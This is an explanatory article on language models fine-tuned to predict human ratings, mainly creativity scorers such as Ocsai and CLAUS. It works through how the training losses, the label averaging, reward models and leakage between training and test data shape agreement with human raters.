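# Language models fine-tuned on human ratings, and how far they can stand in for human judgement

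## Why researchers train models to predict human ratings

A rating model is a language model that researchers have trained on texts paired with the scores people gave them, so that it can score new texts in people's place. Psychologists use rating models to mark creativity tests, testing organisations to mark essays, and AI companies to train chatbots. Human raters' time is scarce, and a rating model is useful to the extent that it gives the scores those raters would have given.

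A creativity test is a simple example of this arrangement. For *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) used answers from 81 psychology students, who had three minutes to name, in Italian, as many original uses for a fork as they could, and three more for a shoe. One student suggested using the fork as a bridge for ants inside an anthill, and another suggested painting with it. Two trained raters scored every answer from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (highly creative). They also scored answers from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o, 4,813 in all, with no labels showing whether a student or the chatbot had written each one. In December 2025, the researchers ran the same answers through three automatic scorers and compared the results with the raters' scores.

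The Alternate Uses Task, which goes back to the American psychologist J. P. Guilford in the mid-twentieth century, measures divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. It asks people to name uses for an object. The object is called the item, and each use is a response. Researchers can count the responses or note how much detail each one contains (its elaboration), but they most often report originality, which they have relied on people to rate.

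### How people score originality

Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty remark in *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research* that nobody is an expert in the creative use of a spoon. Raters therefore get a guide. Under the usual one, which Paul Silvia and colleagues set out in 2008, they consider whether a response is uncommon (few people in the sample gave it), remote (far from what people ordinarily think of) and clever (smart, funny or insightful).

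An idea can have one of these qualities without the others. According to the rater instructions published with *Thematic profile analysis reveals the explanatory power of themes in creative ideas*, a strange or unrelated idea may be rare without being original, and a common idea can score high if its author presents it cleverly. The raters, who were engineers judging design ideas, practised on 44 examples and then gave each idea one number from 1 to 5. They had to decide for themselves how much weight to give a joke relative to rarity.

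Laboratories also word the scale differently. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) used a scale that ran from a very obvious use to a very imaginative one. They avoided the word "common" because people often suggest making art out of bricks, even though that is further from a brick's normal use than building a wall. The difference in wording is small, but a rating model usually learns from several laboratories' pooled scores, which are answers to slightly different questions.

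A single rater's score reflects the rater as well as the response. Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty found that, of three psychology undergraduates who scored 3,236 uses for a box and a rope, one was far harsher than the other two and much better at separating strong responses from weak ones. The three raters' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.42 for the scores as given and 0.56 after allowing for harshness. Domanti's two raters, who had trained until they matched experts, reached 0.93. Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their personal quirks, which raises the score's reliability, the share of its variation that is not rater error.

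Even with more raters, though, scores can be unreliable. In the study by Hass and colleagues, three untrained people recruited online differed considerably in how generous they were overall, but hardly at all in which test-takers they favoured. A larger problem was that someone who did well with a brick might do badly with a knife. With three raters and two objects, the reliability of a person's score was 0.65. The researchers estimated that reaching 0.80 would take four objects, which would mean more responses to read.

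Forthmann and colleagues illustrate what human ratings cost with a hypothetical study that yields 5,000 responses. A rater paid $10 an hour rates 500 responses an hour, or about one every seven seconds, so one rater costs $100, three cost $300, and ten cost $1,000. Three raters might be enough for reasonably precise averages, while a stricter standard might require ten. Hass and colleagues paid less per response, giving each rater $16 to rate 2,091 responses over two days.

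Most laboratories can afford these sums, but time and attention are harder to find. Ten hours of seven-second judgements tire raters and make them less consistent, and rating can delay a study by weeks. A teacher who wants to test a class may have no raters at all. PISA, the international survey of fifteen-year-olds, works on a much larger scale and introduced a creative thinking test in 2022. In *AI-Powered Scoring for Creative Thinking*, Primi, Beaty and colleagues cite the slowness, cost and inconsistency of human scoring as reasons to consider machine scoring for that test.

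One way to reduce raters' workload is to have each rater score only some of the responses and use a statistical model to estimate the rest from the overlap between raters. Forthmann and colleagues recommend this while automatic scoring does not cover every test.

### Semantic distance, the earlier automatic method

Researchers first tried to automate creativity scoring in the 1960s, using features such as the number of words in a response to predict creativity. Semantic distance, the method that later caught on, draws on an old theory that creative ideas join concepts that are far apart in the mind.

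To measure "far apart", a program processes a large body of text and assigns each word a vector, a long list of numbers that works like an arrow in space. Words that occur in similar contexts get arrows pointing in similar directions. For a response of several words, the program combines the arrows into one. It then takes the angle between the arrow for the item and the arrow for the response, and computes:

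semantic distance = 1 − cosine of the angle

The distance between two arrows is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, the arrows for the item "shovel" and the response "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase" are 68 degrees apart. The cosine of 68 degrees is 0.37, so the distance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. For comparison, "coffee" is 0.46 from "drink" and 0.93 from "write".

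Researchers compare such scores with human ones using a correlation, written r, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose raters give four uses for a fork the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a program gives them 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The correlation is 1 even though only one of the program's scores matches the raters', because r ignores differences in level and spread. If the program swaps its scores for the first two uses, r falls to 0.8.

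Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues (2025) report in *CAP* that semantic distance correlates with human ratings at roughly 0.12 to 0.4 for single responses. The correlation rises to 0.45 to 0.85 when researchers compare people by averaging over everything each person wrote. Semantic distance may therefore be adequate for studying group differences, but it is a weak basis for judging which of two single responses people would rate higher.

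One weakness of semantic distance is that it measures only how remote a response is from the prompt, not whether it is clever or even makes sense. "Parliament", offered as a use for a shovel, could score very well. Early versions also gave each word one fixed representation, so a river bank and a savings bank counted as the same thing. Newer versions take context into account and agree with raters somewhat better. But the calculation still uses no human ratings, so if raters consistently reward something other than remoteness, the method can't detect it. Open Creativity Scoring, a University of Denver website that offers free semantic distance scoring, now labels the method "legacy" and recommends that new work use a model trained on human ratings.

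### Training on the ratings themselves

A rating model starts from a pre-trained language model, a program that has adjusted its internal numbers to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous quantity of text. Those numbers come to encode a great deal about how people use language. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of one particular task. For the Alternate Uses Task, each example consists of an item, a response and the score people gave it. After thousands of examples, the model can score responses that were not among them. Pre-training speeds up this learning and often improves the final result. Patterson and colleagues report that the scores from models of this kind often correlate above 0.7 with human ratings of single responses.

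Researchers can also use a prompted judge, a general language model that is given written scoring instructions but isn't trained on ratings. In *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (2025), researchers prompted GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to rate each use from 10 to 50. The prompt said that a creative idea should be both novel and effective, and included no scored examples. Domanti and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o the same instructions as their human raters. A prompted judge takes almost no work to set up, but its scores depend on how the general model interprets a word like "novel", while fine-tuning ties the scores to the ratings given by a particular set of people.

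Creativity researchers have fine-tuned models to rate short stories, metaphors, engineering designs, scientific hypotheses, drawings and suggested uses for a fork. In other fields, essay-marking systems learn from essays that examiners have graded, and developers of translation software train models on people's assessments of translated sentences. The developers then use the predicted scores to compare successive versions of a translation system.

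Chatbot companies also use rating models to train their chatbots. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a rating model learns from many such choices to give the preferred answer the higher score. The company then trains its chatbot to produce answers that score well. A rating model whose scores are used to train another model or select its outputs is called a reward model.

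The human data are choices between two texts, so developers often test reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the text people preferred higher. Random guessing would get about 50%. The four uses for a fork make six pairs, and the program that swapped its first two scores orders five of them as the raters did, so its pairwise accuracy is 83%.

### Ocsai and CLAUS

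Two rating models for the Alternate Uses Task recur throughout the research. Peter Organisciak at the University of Denver developed Ocsai (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence) with Selcuk Acar and Denis Dumas. CLAUS (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring) is part of the Creativity Assessment Platform (CAP), which John Patterson, Roger Beaty and others run at Pennsylvania State University. Both models are free to use through a website, where a researcher uploads a spreadsheet of items and responses and gets it back with a column of scores. Ocsai scores responses from 1 to 5, and CLAUS scores them from 0 to 1.

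| Scorer | Base model | Training data and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Ocsai, original version (2023) | GPT-3 | 27,217 rated responses from nine datasets |
| Ocsai 1.5 (2024) | GPT-3.5 | Open datasets in eleven languages, including other creativity tests |
| Ocsai 1.6 (August 2024) | GPT-4o-mini | Version 1.5 retrained on a newer base |
| Ocsai 2 (2026) | GPT-4.1-mini | All data available to the developers, across languages |
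| CLAUS (2025 paper) | XLM-RoBERTa | 136,621 rated responses; validated in ten languages |

The GPT models in the table are OpenAI's, and XLM-RoBERTa is an older, openly available model that handles many languages. Ocsai 2, the current version, had not yet been released in March, when Organisciak's newsletter, The Creativity Byte, published *Can You Trust AI Scores?* (2026). Open Creativity Scoring's *Score with Ocsai* now lists it first. The main change is that the developers grouped responses with the same meaning across languages, so that a paperweight should earn the same score in Polish as in English.

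The older versions remain on the menu so that other researchers can repeat published work, so the version number is worth checking. Domanti and colleagues used Ocsai 1.6 in December 2025, but the agreement figure still on the Ocsai website comes from the 2023 paper, which used a model built on GPT-3. Although the two versions share a name and a method, that figure does not measure how closely Ocsai 1.6 agrees with human ratings.

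Open Creativity Scoring explains that Ocsai's models train on thousands of human-judged responses "so they learn what originality looks like". The training does not guarantee this, because the data contain only responses and their ratings. If the raters favoured jokes, or marked down anything they did not understand, a model that did the same would agree with them better than a model that did not.

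This difficulty is especially serious for creativity. Human raters judge how uncommon a response is within the sample they are rating. Ocsai and CLAUS score each response using what they learned from earlier samples, so an idea that was rare in the training data but has since become a cliché can still score as rare. A teacher looking for inventive pupils, or a company training a chatbot to write better, wants to know whether an idea is good, but the models were trained only to predict the ratings that a few undergraduates gave.

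## How fine-tuning makes a language model imitate raters

One student in the Italian study suggested using a fork as a bridge for ants. Suppose raters gave this idea 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is now a training example for CLAUS, the multilingual scorer for the Alternate Uses Task. During fine-tuning, the model computes a score for a response, the training program compares it with the score people gave, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the gap smaller. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

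### One response through the model

The developers of CLAUS first put each response into a template, a fixed sentence with blanks for the object and then the response. It begins "Identify how surprising, creative, unexpected, or interesting the following alternative use" and stays in English even when the response is in Polish or Farsi. *Automated Scoring of Scientific Creativity in German* uses a German template for a test in which pupils explain why a classroom has become four degrees warmer. In English it reads "A creative reason for temperature changes in a classroom is", followed by the pupil's explanation. Every explanation gets the same opening, so the word "creative" in the template can't account for any difference between their scores.

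A program then cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones, and replaces each token with a vector. In the version of XLM-RoBERTa that CLAUS is built on, each vector has 768 numbers. Each of the model's twelve layers recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so that the vector reflects the token's context.

To score a text, the model first reduces the last layer's token vectors to a single vector. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) describes two common shortcuts: averaging the vectors of all the tokens, or taking the vector at one fixed position. A regression head then turns the single vector into a score. According to *Decoding-based Regression* (2025), the head is often one linear layer, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant.

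With three numbers instead of 768, the arithmetic fits on one line. Suppose the vector for the ant bridge is (0.5, −1, 2), the head's weights are (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and the constant is 0.1:

score = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.7

The label is 0.9, so the score is 0.2 too low and the squared error is 0.04. For each weight, the training program calculates which direction would reduce the error and how steeply, then moves the weight a small step that way. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become (0.21, 0.08, 0.34), the constant becomes 0.12, and the score for the ant bridge rises to 0.825. The program also adjusts the weights in the twelve layers in the same way, so the vector changes too.

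Real step sizes are much smaller, because a change that improves the predicted score for the ant bridge response may make the predictions for other responses worse. CLAUS was trained for 52,500 steps with a step size of 0.00005, and each step used the combined error on 16 responses. Developers find such settings by trial and error. Goecke and colleagues tried 230 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the predictions closest to the human scores on 1,341 responses outside the training set. The training run with those settings went through its 9,400 training responses 11 times.

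### What pre-training contributes

Nine thousand short responses are enough for fine-tuning because the model has already learned German in pre-training, which takes far more text. Before fine-tuning, "doorstop" and "something to keep a door open" already have similar vectors, so a low rating for one also lowers the score of the other. Pre-training can't teach the model which differences between responses go with high scores or how high those scores should be, so it learns these from the ratings.

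In the original Ocsai, GPT-3 fine-tuned on the full dataset of about 27,000 ratings reached a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of new responses. The correlation stayed above 0.75 when the developers cut the training data to 6,000 responses. Without fine-tuning, and with just 20 scored examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 0.70, only about 0.11 lower than with the full dataset.

Su and Lease found further signs that much of the necessary information is present before fine-tuning. Their method can leave the language model unchanged and train only a small added part, at most 0.04% of the whole. This part goes over the token vectors several times to build a summary suited to the score, instead of averaging them. Across six datasets, the method's scores had a 10.2% higher correlation with the true scores than those of the next-best method. The datasets covered sentence similarity, translation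 quality and code quality, but not creativity.

### How researchers turn ratings into labels

Training requires one number per response, but raters rarely agree on one. The simplest solution is to average their ratings. If three raters give a response 2, 2 and 5, its label is 3. A response that all three rated 3 gets the same label, even though it mildly interested everyone, while the first bored two raters and delighted the third. A model trained on these averages cannot learn the difference. Goecke and colleagues note that controversial responses may matter in education, and suggest that future work look at disagreement between raters as well as agreement.

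A plain average also depends on who did the rating. In the German study, 40 people recruited online each scored about 1,570 explanations. Different explanations went to different raters, so one scored by harsh raters would have had a lower average. The researchers therefore fitted a graded response model, which estimates both how readily each rater gives each score and where each explanation lies on a single underlying scale. They used that position, called the factor score, as the label. A 4 from someone who seldom gives one counts for more than a 4 from someone who gives them freely. The reliability of the labels was 0.74, below the 0.82 that the researchers had expected from simulations.

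CLAUS learned from labels of a similar kind, which its developers computed separately for each experiment. When researchers pool data from several laboratories, they often rescale the labels as well. For a model that scores solutions to design problems, the CLAUS team set the lowest factor score to 0 and the highest to 1. Su and Lease standardise instead:

standardised label = (label − average label) ÷ standard deviation

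The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. Suppose one laboratory's ratings average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. If a team standardises each laboratory's ratings separately, a rating of 3 becomes +2 for the first laboratory and 0 for the second.

That correction makes sense if the first laboratory's raters were stricter, but it erases a real difference if they were reading weaker responses, perhaps from younger children. It's impossible to tell from the ratings alone which it was, unless both laboratories scored some of the same responses. This problem arises in practice for Ocsai 1.5, which was trained on data from 13 publications. The Creativity Byte's *FAQ about Ocsai 1.5* describes its successor, Ocsai 2, as smoothing over more of the biases of particular datasets and judges.

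A label can also be a choice between two responses, as it is for chatbots' reward models. LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing, builds its pairs from readers' votes on stories. Researchers can also turn existing scores into pairs by treating the higher-scored response as the winner. This discards the size of the difference, so a 4.8 against a 1.2 produces the same label as a 3.1 against a 3.0.

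### Why squared error leads to the average rating

Suppose a model has to give one score to a response that raters scored 2, 2 and 5. If it predicts 2, the squared errors are 0, 0 and 9, which total 9. If it predicts 4, they are 4, 4 and 1, which also total 9. Predicting 3 gives the lowest possible total, 6.

The same holds for any set of ratings. Call the prediction g and the average rating that people would give the text m. Each rating differs from g by its own distance from m plus the distance from m to g. Squaring that sum and averaging over raters gives

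average of (rating − g)² = average of (rating − m)² + (m − g)²

The cross term disappears because ratings above m and ratings below it cancel out. The first term on the right is the raters' disagreement, which no prediction can change. The second term is zero only when g equals m. A model that minimises squared error therefore predicts the average rating given the text, called the conditional mean. Training on the three separate ratings instead of their average wouldn't recover the enthusiast's 5, since the best single prediction would still be 3.

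The best prediction depends on how error is measured. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) gives it as the mean under squared error, the median under absolute error, and the most probable value when only an exact match counts. For ratings of 2, 2 and 5, these are 3, 2 and 2. In this example, the choice of loss, the quantity that training minimises, decides whether the third rater's opinion affects the score.

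No response appears often enough in the training data to have a well-measured average rating of its own. The model pools information from responses with similar vectors, so the score for the ant bridge reflects ratings of responses such as other miniature structures and other uses involving insects. A really new idea has few close neighbours in the data, and its score depends on whichever responses it happens to resemble.

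### Why extreme scores become rare

Predicting averages also narrows the range of scores. Write each label as the prediction plus a remainder, the part that the text doesn't reveal. For an ideal predictor, the remainder is uncorrelated with the prediction, because any leftover pattern would allow a better prediction. The variances (squared standard deviations) then add up:

variance of labels = variance of predictions + variance of remainders

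It also follows that the covariance of labels and predictions, which measures how far they vary together, equals the variance of the predictions. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

r = (SD of predictions)² ÷ (SD of predictions × SD of labels) = SD of predictions ÷ SD of labels

The standard deviation of the predictions is r times that of the labels. If r is 0.8 and the labels have a standard deviation of 1.0, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8.

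This has a large effect at the extremes. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 23 labels in 1,000 lie more than two points above the average, compared with only 6 predictions in 1,000. Responses that people rated two points above average get predictions that average only 1.28 points above it (0.8 × 0.8 × 2). A teacher who counts how many of a class's ideas score above some fixed high mark will find fewer with the model's scores than with the raters' scores.

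The predictions are unbiased in one sense, because responses that the ideal model places 1.28 points above the mean have human ratings that also average 1.28 points above it. The model's predictions are too low only for the responses that people rated highest. Stretching the predictions by a factor of 1.25 would restore the original spread but leave their order unchanged and raise the average squared error from 0.36 to 0.40. A correlation doesn't reveal that the predictions are too narrow, because it doesn't depend on their spread.

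Real models can depart from this ideal. For example, if a model has memorised quirks of its training data, its scores for new responses may vary more than their accuracy justifies.

### Writing the score as text

Ocsai's base models are made to produce text, so its developers trained them to write the score as text, for example "2.2", instead of adding a regression head. At each step, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 0.11 when it is 90%.

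Cross-entropy loss does not depend on how far a predicted score is from the correct one. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) points out that if the correct score is 1, the loss is the same whether the model places a given probability on 5 or on 2. *REAL* (2026) makes the same criticism. *Decoding-based Regression* acknowledges the objection but argues that writing numbers as tokens is still a natural approach.

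Training a language model to write ratings as text can preserve disagreement among raters. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If raters give a certain kind of response a 2 two-thirds of the time and a 5 the rest of the time, an ideal model trained on their separate ratings puts two-thirds of its probability on 2 and one-third on 5, whereas a regression head would average the ratings. However, the text-writing model has to learn from examples that 2 is closer to 3 than to 5. Su and Lease report that text-writing models can match or beat other formats after very large-scale training, on more data than most projects have.

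Much of this extra information disappears if the program keeps only the most likely token. If the model puts 60% on a score of 3 and 40% on 4 for one response, and 60% on 3 and 40% on 2 for another, both come out as 3, although the first has the higher expected score. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows that this can happen whenever two sets of probabilities have the same peak, so scores clump on a few values. Averaged labels probably add to the clumping. Three raters using whole numbers from 1 to 5 can produce only 13 different averages, some much more common than others, and the common ones are likely to become peaks. Researchers have observed clumping in Ocsai's scores.

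Language models that are prompted to rate texts also tend to favour particular scores. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), two of Meta's Llama models rated the coherence of texts on a scale from 2 to 6 and mostly gave a 4. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family tended to give a 2, so the texts themselves are unlikely to explain both patterns.

A simple remedy is to multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results. For the two responses above, this gives 3.4 and 2.6. The Creativity Byte describes a case from Ocsai in which experts had given "use a paperclip to remove grout" a score of 2.5. The model's top guess was 2.2, with 2.6 equally likely, and the weighted average of all its guesses was 2.5. Across the test data, weighting raised the correlation with human judges from 0.781 to 0.812. *Know When to Trust*, the preprint that describes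 the method, used more than 20,000 responses. It reached a correlation of 0.823 by adding two techniques, one of which combined several models' scores.

Open Creativity Scoring's *API Reference* now lists weighted scoring as the default, but version 1.5 doesn't support it. The option appeared in March 2026, three months after the Italian team scored its fork and shoe ideas. Two studies that report using Ocsai may therefore have derived their scores from the model in different ways.

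The weighted average also helps models other than Ocsai. For prompted judges, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that it beat the likeliest answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Developers can also train a model to minimise the squared error of its weighted average. The model still writes text, but it is trained towards the same conditional mean as a regression head, so an ideal version's scores would have the same narrowed spread.

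### Learning from choices between two texts

When the label is a choice, there is no human score for the model to match. Reward models usually still have a head that gives each text a score, but the training applies to two scores at once. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, converts the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that people will prefer text A to text B:

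probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability that people prefer A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.8) = 1 ÷ 1.45, or about 69%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people preferred. If they preferred A, the loss is −ln(0.69) = 0.37, and the training program raises A's score slightly and lowers B's. If they preferred B, the loss is −ln(0.31) = 1.17, and the program makes a larger correction in the opposite direction.

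The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same loss. A reward model's score therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike a rating of 4 out of 5. The comparisons are also usually between answers to the same question, so they provide little information about how a good poem should score relative to a good recipe.

This training also produces a kind of average. If 69% of people prefer A, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 0.8. The gap is the same whether everyone finds the choice difficult and leans slightly towards A, or two groups with firm and opposite tastes split 69 to 31.

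Few studies of creativity have trained models on both scores and pairs from the same data. A master's thesis from spring 2026 did so with responses to the test introduced in *The Scientific Creative Thinking Test (SCTT)*. The test asks people for hypotheses, research questions and experimental designs. Patterson and colleagues quote one item in which people drive past a field with hundreds of large holes and have to suggest what the holes might be for. The thesis fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 2, an openly available model. When trained to predict the human scores directly, the model reached a correlation of 0.74 on the test set.

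In the other approach, the model compared two responses at a time and chose which was more creative. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turned these choices into scores. A response gains points for each win, and gains more for beating a highly ranked response. These scores agreed with the human ones at 0.69.

Regression had an advantage here because people had already scored the responses, and turning those scores into pairs discarded the size of the differences. The gap of 0.05 is small and comes from one test and one family of models, so it doesn't show that pairs are worse where people find it easier to choose between responses than to score them. Other results in the thesis may matter more. The larger model did no better than the smaller one under matched training conditions. Human judges disagreed most about the most creative responses, where the models were also least reliable.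 The thesis concluded that better labels would help more than bigger models or a different training format.

### Judges that write a verdict

A model can also write its judgement as text. Such a model, called a generative judge, reads one or more texts and writes a score or says which text is better, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Developers can fine-tune it on examples that include both the reasoning and the final judgement.

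Chiang and colleagues compared several versions of this approach. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on about 100,000 examples and tested it on four sets of chatbot answers. GPT-4 produced the training scores, so the results compare formats but don't measure how well any of them imitates people.

| Training loss for the score | Score taken from | Reasoning first | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
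| Cross-entropy | Likeliest token | No | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | Likeliest token | Yes | 0.557 |
| Squared error | Weighted average | No | 0.623 |
| Squared error, plus cross-entropy | Weighted average | Yes | 0.650 |

Treating the score as a number helped more than reasoning did. Without fine-tuning, the weighted average had a correlation of only 0.247, so in this case a small model depended heavily on its training examples.

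Whether reasoning helps depends on the setting. For prompted judges, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that judging without reasoning was better in 30 of 40 comparisons when researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probability. This is probably because a written argument commits the model to one score. After writing a paragraph in praise of a response, for example, the model puts nearly all the probability on a score of 4, so averaging changes little.

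In the best-performing version that Chiang and colleagues trained, the model first wrote its own reasoning and a score for each training example. The researchers then replaced that score with the original label, so an argument that had led the model to a 2 could be paired with a 4. This worked better than training only on reasoning from GPT-4, by 0.094 in average correlation, because the training text was the kind the model would later write itself. No rater wrote or approved any of this reasoning, so it would be a mistake to read it as the raters' reasons.

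### A rater's insight and a rater's habit

If raters favour jokes, none of these training objectives will filter the preference out. Suppose a rating is the sum of the idea's merit, an extra half point if the response is a joke, and random error. The error averages out over many ratings, but the bonus remains because it depends on the text, so the average rating for a given text includes both the merit and the bonus. Even if only one rater in four gives the bonus, it raises a joke's average rating by an eighth of a point.

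Statistical corrections for harshness don't remove biases that most raters share. They adjust for raters who are strict or generous overall, but if most raters like jokes, jokes will still get higher ratings. Goecke and colleagues consider reliable human biases unlikely in their data because they had so many raters, though they don't rule them out. But adding raters would not remove a taste that most of them share, and more data would only let the model copy it more exactly. The tastes reflected in the labels depend on whom the researchers recruit, since experts and lay readers don't always like the same things.

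One pupil in that study explained the warmer classroom by saying that a supernatural person from another dimension had made the sun hotter, an answer that counted as highly creative. Raters may have admired the pupil's imagination, or they may just have welcomed something unusual after reading hundreds of answers about radiators. People who give an idea the same score often explain it in different terms. The label is the same high number whatever the reason, and training on it helps raise the model's scores for similar supernatural explanations.

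## What agreement on held-out responses shows

A language model can memorise the ratings in its training data, so its agreement with those ratings proves little. Developers therefore set some rated responses aside before training, then compare the trained model's predicted scores for them with the scores people gave. If they pick these responses at random from the same collection as the training data, the test is called in-domain. Most published agreement figures come from in-domain tests. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* noted in 2025 that tests on data from completely new studies remain scarce.

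Goecke and colleagues followed the usual procedure with their question about the warmer classroom. The 1,272 pupils, aged roughly 11 to 18, came from 52 classes. After removing repeated answers, the researchers randomly divided the remaining 13,423 explanations, using 70% for training, 10% for choosing the settings and 20% for the final test. Once they had dropped three outliers, the predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.80 on the 2,682 test explanations.

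The middle 10% is kept separate because the best of 230 combinations of settings scores highest partly by luck. The winning combination reached 0.81 on the explanations used to choose it and almost the same on the untouched ones. The researchers read this as a sign that the model had not overfitted, meaning that it had not learned accidents of its particular training examples. But this test can't detect whether the model fits one question or one group of raters too closely, because all three parts of the data have the same question and raters.

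### What the training and test responses have in common

A model trained on thousands of rated uses for a brick learns that a doorstop is a common one. That helps it rate new uses for a brick, but not uses for a spoon. If a collection covers several objects, differences between the objects can also raise the correlation with human ratings. Suppose raters give uses for a tire an average of 3 and uses for a brick an average of 2. A model that gave every tire response a 3 and every brick response a 2 would have a positive correlation with the ratings, although it couldn't tell a good use for a tire from a bad one.

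The raters' tastes also carry over from the training ratings to the test ratings. A model that has learned that these raters like jokes will correctly predict how they rate jokes in the test set, but it would be wrong about raters who dislike jokes. The wording of the instructions matters for the same reason, since a model trained on ratings of how "imaginative" a use is will do best on a test that uses the same word.

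These effects are hard to separate from real learning. On Polish test responses, Ocsai 1.5 reached a correlation of 0.67, against 0.49 for the original English-only model. Training on Polish presumably helped, but the newer model had also trained on other responses from the same Polish datasets. The Creativity Byte notes that the gap might be narrower on a new Polish dataset with different judges.

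The training and held-out sets often share authors. The German researchers split their data by explanation, not by pupil, and each pupil had contributed about ten distinct explanations on average. Each explanation had a 0.3 chance of being left out of the training set, so for a pupil with ten, the chance that all were left out is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. A pupil who said a supernatural person heats the sun may well have given a similar explanation in another answer. Keeping all of a pupil's answers on the same side of the split would prevent this overlap.

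The most direct form of leakage is a test response that also appears in the training data. More than a quarter of the German explanations were repeats, which is why the researchers removed them before splitting. To see what repeats can do, suppose a model has a correlation of 0.70 on truly new responses, so that it accounts for 0.70² = 49% of the variance in their ratings. Now suppose a quarter of the test set consists of copies, with ratings that vary as much as the others, and the model reproduces those ratings exactly:

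share of variance = 0.75 × 49% + 0.25 × 100% = 62%

The correlation is the square root of 0.62, or 0.79. The model has gained 0.09 without getting any better at scoring new ideas.

Removing only exact copies can leave variants of the same response in both the training and test sets. According to The Creativity Byte, earlier work on Ocsai removed only exact copies, so "paperweight" could be in the training set and "Weight (paper)" in the test set. For Ocsai 1.5, the developers treated such variants as one response. They also ran the original model on the new English test data, excluding anything it had trained on, and its correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.77 for Ocsai 1.5. The newsletter attributes the low figure partly to the stricter removal of duplicates and partly to more varied data, so the drop from 0.81 on the original test doesn't measure leakage alone.

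Whether repeated responses make a test unfair depends on what the model is used for. If a psychologist gives the brick task to another 500 students, many will suggest using the brick as a paperweight, and a model that has memorised the usual rating for that answer will save work. An agreement figure that includes repeats describes the model's performance on this job reasonably well, but it is poor evidence about how the model would score an idea that nobody in the training data had.

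### The main results

| Responses scored | Model | Rated responses | r on held-out responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects, English | Original Ocsai (2023) | 27,217 | 0.81 |
| Reasons for a warmer classroom, German | XLM-RoBERTa (2024) | 13,423 | 0.80 |
| Metaphors | RoBERTa and GPT-2 (2025) | 4,589 | 0.72 and 0.70 |
| Uses for objects, ten languages | CLAUS (2025) | 136,621 | 0.65 to 0.77, depending on language |

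The largest collection of rated responses didn't produce the highest correlation. CLAUS had ten times as many as the German model, but they came from many laboratories and languages. The German model only had to learn one panel's ratings on one question.

The Ocsai result comes from *Beyond Semantic Distance* (Organisciak, Acar, Dumas and Berthiaume, 2023). The correlation was 0.81 overall but differed widely between objects. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) lists the correlation for each of 21 objects, using an early version of the dataset with 20,121 responses. It was 0.91 for a tire, a shoe and pants, but 0.64 for a brick and 0.56 for a rope. A shortage of examples can't be the reason, because the brick had 5,162 responses and the tire only 412.

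Rater error may be part of the explanation. In the data that Forthmann and colleagues analysed, the three undergraduates who scored uses for a box and a rope agreed at only 0.42. If Ocsai's rope ratings were as noisy, no model could have predicted them well. The breakdown also shows that the overall correlation of 0.81 somewhat overstates the model's performance, since the 21 separate correlations average about 0.74 when weighted by the number of responses. The overall figure is probably higher because rating levels differ between objects or between studies, as in the example of the tire and the brick.

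In *Automatic Scoring of Metaphor Creativity with Large Language Models*, DiStefano, Patterson and Beaty (2025) collected metaphors from 1,546 people and fine-tuned two small open models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to score them. Both models matched human ratings far better than semantic distance, which reached a correlation of 0.42. On metaphor prompts that were not in the training data, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for RoBERTa and from 0.70 to 0.63 for GPT-2, so familiarity with the prompts accounted for only a small part of the agreement. However, a new prompt changes only one of the things that training and test data usually share.

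Patterson and colleagues report held-out correlations for other creative tasks: 0.72 for scientific ideas, 0.78 for solutions to design problems, 0.73 to 0.86 for short stories, depending on the language, and 0.81 for drawings, which a separate image model scores. The design model also predicts how effective people think a solution is, but with a correlation of only 0.63. Effectiveness may be harder to judge from a short text, or the raters may have agreed on it less. Researchers test reward models in the same way, but on pairs instead of scores, and LitBench's 78% comes from such a test.

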